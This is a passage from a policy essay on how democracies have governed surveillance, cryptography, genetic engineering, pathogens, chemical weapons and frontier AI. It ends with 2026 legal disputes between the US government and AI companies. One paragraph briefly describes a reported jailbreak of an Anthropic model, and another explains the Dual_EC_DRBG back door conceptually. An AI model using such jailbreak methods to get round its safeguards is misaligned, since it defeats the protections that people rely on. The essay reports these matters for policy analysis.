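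This conclusion is stronger evidence than an outsider's complaint about secrecy, because most of the people who reached it had read the classified material. It resembles the advice of Oppenheimer's committee on the hydrogen bomb. A government that says an AI policy is too sensitive to discuss can test that claim by giving security clearances to a mixed group of independent people and asking them whether the classified material would change the argument.

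The government still controlled exports of encryption, using the same kind of power that it later used on two Anthropic models. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department replied that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. A district judge held that computer source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and no rehearing followed. The case therefore set no binding precedent, but it made officials defend their rules in public while industry was also pressing for looser ones.

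### A standard with a possible back door

In 2006 NIST published methods for generating the random numbers used to make encryption keys. The NSA developed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It used two published constants, *P* and *Q*, both points on a mathematical curve, and a hidden number, *s*. The generator produced its output from *sQ* and the next value of *s* from *sP*.

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that anyone who had chosen the constants so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d*, could predict all later output from a small sample. They could work out *sQ* from the sample and multiply it by *d* to get the next hidden number, because *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*. Others could not feasibly calculate *d*, and nobody outside the agency could prove that the NSA had it.

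Dual_EC_DRBG remained a federal standard for years after this warning. In September 2013, newspapers reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST advised people to stop using the method. NIST removed it from draft guidance in 2014 and completed the withdrawal in 2015. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made the method its default under a secret $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had knowingly put a back door in its products.

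The affair damaged NIST's reputation as a neutral adviser, although its staff may not have known what the NSA was doing. NIST now houses CAISI, which also needs outsiders to trust the tests it conducts partly with security agencies.

### Secret cooperation and open proposals

| Arrangement | Who knew at first | How long before the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | A few officials, executives and senators | 30 years |
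| Wiretaps without court orders | The White House, the NSA, some companies, a few legislators and a judge | 4 years |
| Court orders for everyone's call records | The court, the intelligence committees and the companies | 7 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG's suspected back door | Probably a few people at the NSA | 1 year for the suspicion, 7 for the documents |
| Clipper | Everyone | Announced at the start |

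SHAMROCK and Clipper differed in more than secrecy. SHAMROCK needed the consent of three companies, whereas Clipper needed millions of customers to buy products containing the chip. The history also includes only the secret programmes that were exposed.

Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG make a fairer comparison, because each could have given American officials a way into other people's encryption. Clipper, the open scheme, collapsed within about three years. Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspected back door, stayed in a federal standard for about nine years. Researchers pointed out its mathematical weakness in the second year, but it remained in the standard because officials did not have to defend it.

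The government can also win an open debate. In October 1994, while the Clipper proposal was struggling, Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to build networks that police could tap with legal authority. Civil liberties groups fought the bill and won some limits, including an exemption for internet services. The final law gave the police most of what they wanted, and its terms were public.

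### Did the statutes make interception accountable?

Interception has been under more legal control since 1978 than it was during SHAMROCK. A company now receives a written directive instead of a request made in person, and it can challenge the directive in court. Yahoo did so in 2007 and lost the following year, while facing the threat of heavy fines. In 2011 the surveillance court held that part of the NSA's collection was unconstitutional, and the agency changed its methods. But the public learned of Yahoo's role and the 2011 ruling only in 2013, after Snowden's leak. Judges and some legislators could therefore review interception long before voters had the information to judge the agencies or their reviewers.

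Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, is the main test today. It lets the government compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). US agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from those targets, and can search them without a warrant.

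Congress made 56 changes to tighten the rules in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. These totals alone are not enough to determine how much of the fall the new law caused, and CyberScoop found that supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret them. SHAMROCK published no figures that people could have debated in this way.

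Section 702 also had an expiry date, so its supporters had to win a public vote to renew it. On 11 June 2026 they lost a House vote by 198 to 218, on a bill that needed a two-thirds majority (*House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The law lapsed the next day. Collection continues because the court had approved another year of it in March, and existing orders outlast the statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. The March order is still secret, although the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked officials to publish it.

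Supporters want to renew Section 702 before Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). One Republican senator plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In November, Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing this plan because it would let legislators avoid a separate debate on whether agencies should need a warrant to search Americans' messages. Negotiators had not settled the question by mid-November.

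If Congress does nothing, the authority to collect runs out on 17 March 2027, and the government will generally need a court order for each target it wants to wiretap under FISA. But in June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. Under such an order, the companies would again rely mainly on the president's word that they were acting lawfully.

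## How did democracies govern genetic engineering and dangerous chemicals?

Genetic engineering began in university laboratories, and some of the scientists who developed it were the first to restrict it. They published their worries, so the public could debate the technology almost from the start, unlike the atomic bomb. Later rules on dangerous pathogens and on chemicals with military uses also relied less on state secrecy than those on atomic energy or interception. Despite this openness, many private laboratories did not have to follow the rules on biology.

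### Scientists pause their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which copied this recombinant DNA as they multiplied. Some researchers feared that a common gut bacterium carrying a toxin gene or DNA from a cancer-causing virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments the group considered riskiest. The group had no power to enforce the request, but apparently everyone complied.

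About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions were physical containment (airlocks, filters and safety cabinets) and biological containment (weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory). Researchers were to keep postponing a few of the most dangerous experiments.

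Several lawyers spoke at the meeting, and journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until it ended. Environmental groups, laboratory technicians' unions and people who lived near the laboratories had no representatives. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work, but complained that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

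The agenda was narrow too. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, and the participants concentrated on laboratory accidents. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that this narrowed the public debate for years afterwards. Biologists are well placed to judge how strong a laboratory's containment should be, but they have no special authority on whether society should develop the technology, who should profit from it or what armies might do with it. Dahl's missile designers similarly had no special authority on whether to threaten a city.

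Asilomar's defenders reply that a broader meeting would have taken longer to arrange and might have agreed on nothing. The scientists called the moratorium within about a year of the first successful experiments, when few laboratories could do the work and hardly anyone had money at stake. They acted at the stage when, in Collingridge's terms, a technology is still easy to control. This is a good defence of the moratorium, which was temporary and cautious, but a weaker defence of settling the terms for resuming, because by then the riskiest experiments had stopped and there was time to hear from other people.

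### Guidelines for those who took the money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines, which NIH released on 23 June 1976. The guidelines sorted laboratories into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and banned some experiments.

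Scientists dominated the committee at first. In 1978 the health secretary enlarged it to 25 members and reserved about a third of the seats for people who knew about subjects such as law, public attitudes and the environment. The committee usually met in public, and NIH published proposed changes for comment. Over the next few years it relaxed many of the rules, as experiments suggested early fears had been exaggerated.

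The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so a company that paid for its own research could ignore them. Several bills in Congress in 1977 and 1978 would have extended the rules to everyone, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily, much as governments now accept voluntary commitments from AI companies. This voluntary approach also made the system less open, because the committee reviewed companies' plans for large-scale production in closed session to protect trade secrets.

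In August 2026, half a century later, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers a wider range of biological hazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including privately funded projects. It would still not cover institutions that take no NIH money, and NIH asked the public for ideas on "encouraging voluntary compliance" among them.

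The proposal would increase transparency more than it would extend the rules' reach. Currently, people can request NIH's accident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), institutions would have to post every report on a public website, including those on minor accidents that they need not send to NIH.

### A nun, a clerk and five other residents

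Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, acted without waiting for Congress. Harvard planned a special facility for recombinant DNA research, and a local weekly newspaper reported that the plan had divided the university's scientists. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. After a second hearing on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

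The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. According to Cambridge Day, the board's seven members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. None had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing arguments from scientists on both sides.

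In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. The council adopted the recommendations the following February, in a vote that the Harvard Crimson reported was unanimous. Even the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a complete ban, voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required institutions to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city Biohazards Committee for review, and train all laboratory staff.

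Scientists on both sides respected the process. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had opposed the research and lost, said the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself", and Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, according to The Harvard Crimson. This is fairly good evidence that lay people can learn enough to judge a technical dispute, and it makes the board an obvious precedent for involving citizens in decisions about AI. However, the supporters had the more polished argument, according to Cambridge Day, so presentation as well as evidence may have swayed the board.

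The board's task was also limited. The council had asked it to examine containment methods, compliance and accident procedures, much the same subjects that the scientists had chosen at Asilomar. The residents could therefore check the experts' conclusions on those subjects, but they had much less opportunity to raise others.

The ordinance covered any institution in the city that used the technology, whoever paid for the work, so it closed the gap in the federal guidelines within Cambridge. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that when companies became interested in manufacturing with recombinant DNA, the council revived the dormant board in 1980 to study that as well. The ordinance did not drive the industry away. APHA (2000), a public health conference paper, mentions the many laboratories that Harvard and MIT had since attracted to Cambridge or produced.

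### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a harder question about openness in 2011. Two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The experiments might help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but they might also help someone make a dangerous virus deliberately, or lead to an accidental escape.

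The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended in late 2011 that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods. Oppenheimer's committee had drawn a similar distinction between policy and technical detail, but it worked badly here. Other flu researchers said they needed to know the mutations to monitor wild viruses, and officials had no system for sending the details only to people who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this type of research, and the pause lasted a year.

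The following March the board read revised papers and reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting's agenda had favoured publication. Both papers appeared in full within a few months. The dispute came so late because nobody had seriously examined the security risks before funding the experiments. By 2011 the viruses existed and many scientists already knew the results.

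### Reviews without names

In October 2014, the White House publicly paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, after safety lapses in unrelated work at government laboratories. People usually call such experiments gain-of-function research, although the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. NIH sent 18 letters about the pause to 14 institutions, but the Congressional Research Service still could not determine with certainty which of 36 projects had stopped when it published *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

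The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review framework. NIH and the department's other funding agencies would refer a proposal to a departmental group if they reasonably expected the work to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The group weighed the risks and benefits and gave the agency nonbinding advice.

The group deliberated in private, and outsiders did not know who belonged to it. According to *High-Risk Research*, a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, two of the awards that went through the framework involved making pathogens more transmissible. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* quotes the auditors' conclusion that, because the group's membership was not public, it was unclear whether it had the necessary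 expertise. The research was not classified, and naming the reviewers would not help anyone make a virus. The auditors recommended publishing the group's composition and expertise, but the department had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

There were arguments for the secrecy, such as the risk of harassment, and the system as a whole was not careless. Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that American oversight of pathogen research was arguably the most rigorous in the world and that each policy had followed years of consultation. But consultation on the rules did not let the public see how officials applied them.

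### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that would have combined the separate rules on pandemic pathogens and other dual-use biology. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump blocked it with an executive order. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement.

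The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that have any of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers any biological agent that can cause harm, while earlier policies focused on listed pathogens or those that could cause a pandemic.

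A single review body will examine proposals that might cross the line. It must publish its members' names and report each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. This addresses part of the complaint about the 2017 framework. The policy calls the body independent, but the funding agencies set it up and officials can sit on it, so it is independent mainly of the researchers whose proposals it reviews.

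The new definitions are harder to defend. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hinder work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Huxiu reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension continues until the review body is working and agencies have issued guidance, which the policy required by mid-November.

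An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. This penalty is severe for a university but doesn't affect a company that doesn't seek federal grants. The policy "strongly encourages" such companies to adopt similar oversight, and states that stopping all dangerous research in the United States would require a new law. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

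Private laboratories do face some regulation. A 2002 statute requires anyone who holds certain pathogens or toxins, known as select agents, to register with the government, and officials can fine those who break the rules. In 2023 the programme covered 226 organisations. But it applies only to agents on an official list, so a company could still do risky experiments on an unlisted pathogen.

### Industry helps write a treaty

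The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, binds private companies. It bans chemical weapons, and international inspectors check ordinary factories because many weapon ingredients also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, can go into ink or mustard gas.

American chemical manufacturers helped persuade the Senate not to approve an earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol, in the 1920s. By the late 1980s their successors wanted a ban. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, and Western companies had sold it materials and equipment. A treaty offered companies a better reputation and rules that would also bind their competitors. Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva, and governments tested draft inspection procedures at working plants.

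Companies helped the negotiators work out what inspectors needed to see. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

- **Schedule 1** covers weapons such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Governments may permit only tiny quantities, for purposes such as medical research.
- **Schedule 2** covers ingredients with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. Companies must declare production above fairly low thresholds.
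- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The thresholds are much higher.

Inspectors check that a plant's activities match its declaration and that it is not making or diverting undeclared chemicals. They do not need the recipe for a company's new pesticide. Under rules called managed access, a company can cover equipment, lock away documents and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. It must then try to show by other means that what it hid has nothing to do with weapons.

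Analysing a sample could reveal much more than the inspectors need, including the company's formula, so they can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode. The software then compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and reports only the matches. AI testers might sometimes use a similar method, for example by running agreed tests inside a company's system and taking away only the scores, though nobody has a complete library of dangerous AI abilities.

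### When the treaty became law for companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, so each member must pass laws that apply to people and companies on its territory. The United States was slow to do this, so for its first three years as a member, inspections did not reach its private chemical industry. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the legislation to carry it out until October 1998, and inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in 2000.

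Under the 1998 Act, the government can fine a company for refusing an inspection or failing to keep records, and making a chemical weapon is a serious crime. But an owner can refuse entry until officials obtain a warrant, so a judge can check what the inspectors are doing. The Act also exempts companies' confidential information from the Freedom of Information Act, so citizens generally cannot read what a nearby factory has declared. The president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

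The system has worked better on companies than on governments that cheat. Investigators found that Syria's government used chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The treaty's lists of chemicals can also fall behind. Members added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, although the treaty already banned any toxic chemical intended as a weapon.

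### Speed and legal force

| Rules | Who took part | What was public | What was enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA** | Biologists, joined later by people from law, ethics and public health | The rules and most meetings, but not companies' production plans | Conditions on NIH funding; other laboratories could volunteer |
| **Cambridge ordinance** | Seven residents, scientists from both sides and the elected council | The council's hearings, the board's findings and the votes | Legal duties for every institution in the city |
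| **US pathogen policies** | Officials and expert advisers | The policies, but few reviews; from 2026, the reviewers' names and a yearly report | Conditions on federal funding; a separate statute for listed pathogens |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Governments and the chemical industry | The treaty and lists, but not most details about individual plants | Inspections, fines and criminal law in each member state |

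The chemical rules were binding even though industry helped write them. Companies wanted their competitors to face the same duties, and legislatures could then impose those duties on everyone. But the process was slow, with two decades between the start of serious negotiations in 1980 and the first inspection of an American company. Restrictions on genetic engineering came faster. Berg and his colleagues stopped the riskiest DNA experiments with a letter, and Cambridge had a binding ordinance within eight months of its first hearing.

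A voluntary pause can be useful while legislators write a law, provided they do write it. With recombinant DNA, the pause and the guidelines calmed public fears, and evidence of low risk weakened the case for the bills in Congress. Having no general law may have been reasonable for most recombinant DNA research, but there was still none when scientists began making bird flu more transmissible.

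## What happened when the US government and AI companies disagreed in 2026?

The United States had no general law on frontier AI in 2026, so when officials disagreed with AI companies, they used statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. The Pentagon used laws on the security of government supply chains against Anthropic, and the Commerce Department used export controls. OpenAI delayed a release without receiving a public order.

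### An ultimatum from the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the first dispute began, and the two sides agree on most of the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping them.

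In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. (In 1945, the Army similarly suggested to ITT that it would not want to be the only company holding out.) Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency, or he might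 use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*.

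Hegseth signed the formal designation afterwards, on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael was still negotiating with Amodei by email and told him "I think we are very close here".

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei had already conceded that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The best evidence for the government's worry is Michael's account of a December meeting. He says Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Few commanders would want to call a supplier during an operation, and voters could not remove the supplier if it gave the wrong answer.

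The Pentagon also pointed to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Amodei told officials before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

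Anthropic argued that a supplier may decline terms without being punished. It had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another company, and nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. Ending the contract would have been ordinary bargaining, but Hegseth's ban was compulsion. As written, it applied even to work unrelated to the military, such as a maker of army boots using Claude to answer customers' emails.

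The two principles are compatible, since elected officials can decide what the military does without having a right to any particular company's help. But a contract cannot settle whether the law on surveillance is good enough. If Amodei is right that it is out of date, the remedy is a new statute. A clause in one company's terms protects citizens only until the company drops it or officials find another supplier. The Pentagon has since made switching suppliers easier. Michael said in May that it would "never again" depend on a single AI supplier, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Having several suppliers is sensible for a military, but it also makes each company's refusal a weaker check.

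### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under a 2010 procurement law. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic did not see the written reasons for that second designation until 19 March, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

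Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which restored the situation as it stood on 27 February while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But the court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and did not want judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026.

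On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. To prove unlawful retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then show that it would have done the same anyway.

Lin found that Amodei's public argument about military AI was protected speech, and the government did not dispute that its measures would deter people from speaking. The evidence of motive came largely from officials' words. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.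 Lin disagreed, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

This last point is weaker than the others. The dispute became public at about the time the negotiations reached a crisis, so the timing alone cannot show whether officials were punishing the speech or the refusal. The breadth of the measures is better evidence, since banning Claude from the housing finance agency did nothing to protect soldiers.

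Lin also found that the government had abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Once the Pentagon installs a model, the company cannot access it. Anthropic could have explained this if officials had given it notice and a chance to reply, as the Constitution's guarantee of due process required. The government still argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. At a July hearing, its lawyers said that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, Huamani reports. But that is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's were technically no riskier than others.

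In September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was right about the law, because Lin's judgment did not cover the designation under the 2018 Act. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* nonetheless makes the announcement sound like defiance of Lin.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The decision depended largely on wording. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 Act covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. The majority read "manipulate" to mean simply skilful control, with or without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and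 the Pentagon will need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". On her reading, the Act does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially declared a security threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, emphasizes this warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

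The majority has a point that Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in 2010. But Henderson's reading seems better, because every AI developer controls its models through training. If that control is enough to make a developer a potential supply chain risk, then all of them are, and Anthropic differs from the rest in having refused.

The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its speech. The majority excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since put its case to the Pentagon and lost. The two rulings are compatible because Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott, while the appeals court was judging a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's systems. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law.

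As a result, other agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, published in the legal publication Lawfare on 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

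The Pentagon began moving to other suppliers without waiting for either court. By June it had completed about two-thirds of the move, MeriTalk reports. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to return as a customer.

### Two models disappear for 18 days

The second dispute began on 12 June, when Anthropic received an export-control directive about two new models. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of users. The directive required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those who worked for the company or lived in the United States. Export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude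 Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had described the evidence only orally. The company understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When the controls ended, Anthropic said the concern had come from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

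Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, and officials may have known something they did not tell the company. Its argument about consistency is harder to dismiss, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and a rule blocking any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every release. Either the government had a more serious reason or it was holding Anthropic to a standard it did not apply to other companies, and nobody outside the discussions could tell which. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

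The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter that Reuters had seen, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before they caused trouble
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
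- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos returned only for American organisations at first.

The directive did not breach the disclaimer of licensing in Executive Order 14409, because the order leaves export controls alone. But after 30 June Anthropic had something very like a licence. The government had set conditions on the sale of its models, including models it had not yet built, and could withdraw permission if Anthropic broke them. A licensing statute would normally also provide published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal, but Anthropic got none of these. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which courts usually review agencies' decisions, so a lawsuit would probably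 have had to rest on the Constitution.

Foreign customers had even less recourse, because they could not vote against the American officials who had cut off access. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI.

### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview after pressure from the administration, which had not issued a directive. Altman wrote on X that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Smillie reports that when OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, it said the government's leadership had given it a green light.

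Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which OpenAI made "many changes". He did not say what the changes were. They might have been useful security fixes that the company was glad to make, or they might have included something users would have objected to. He said government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next release to go more smoothly.

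OpenAI's reference to a green light suggests that it did not feel free to go ahead, since a company that may legally release a product does not need one. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, but Anthropic's example may have been enough to make it feel that way.

### When does pressure break the law?

The leading case on informal pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce a third party to punish or suppress speech. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion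 by considering the official's tone and powers, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

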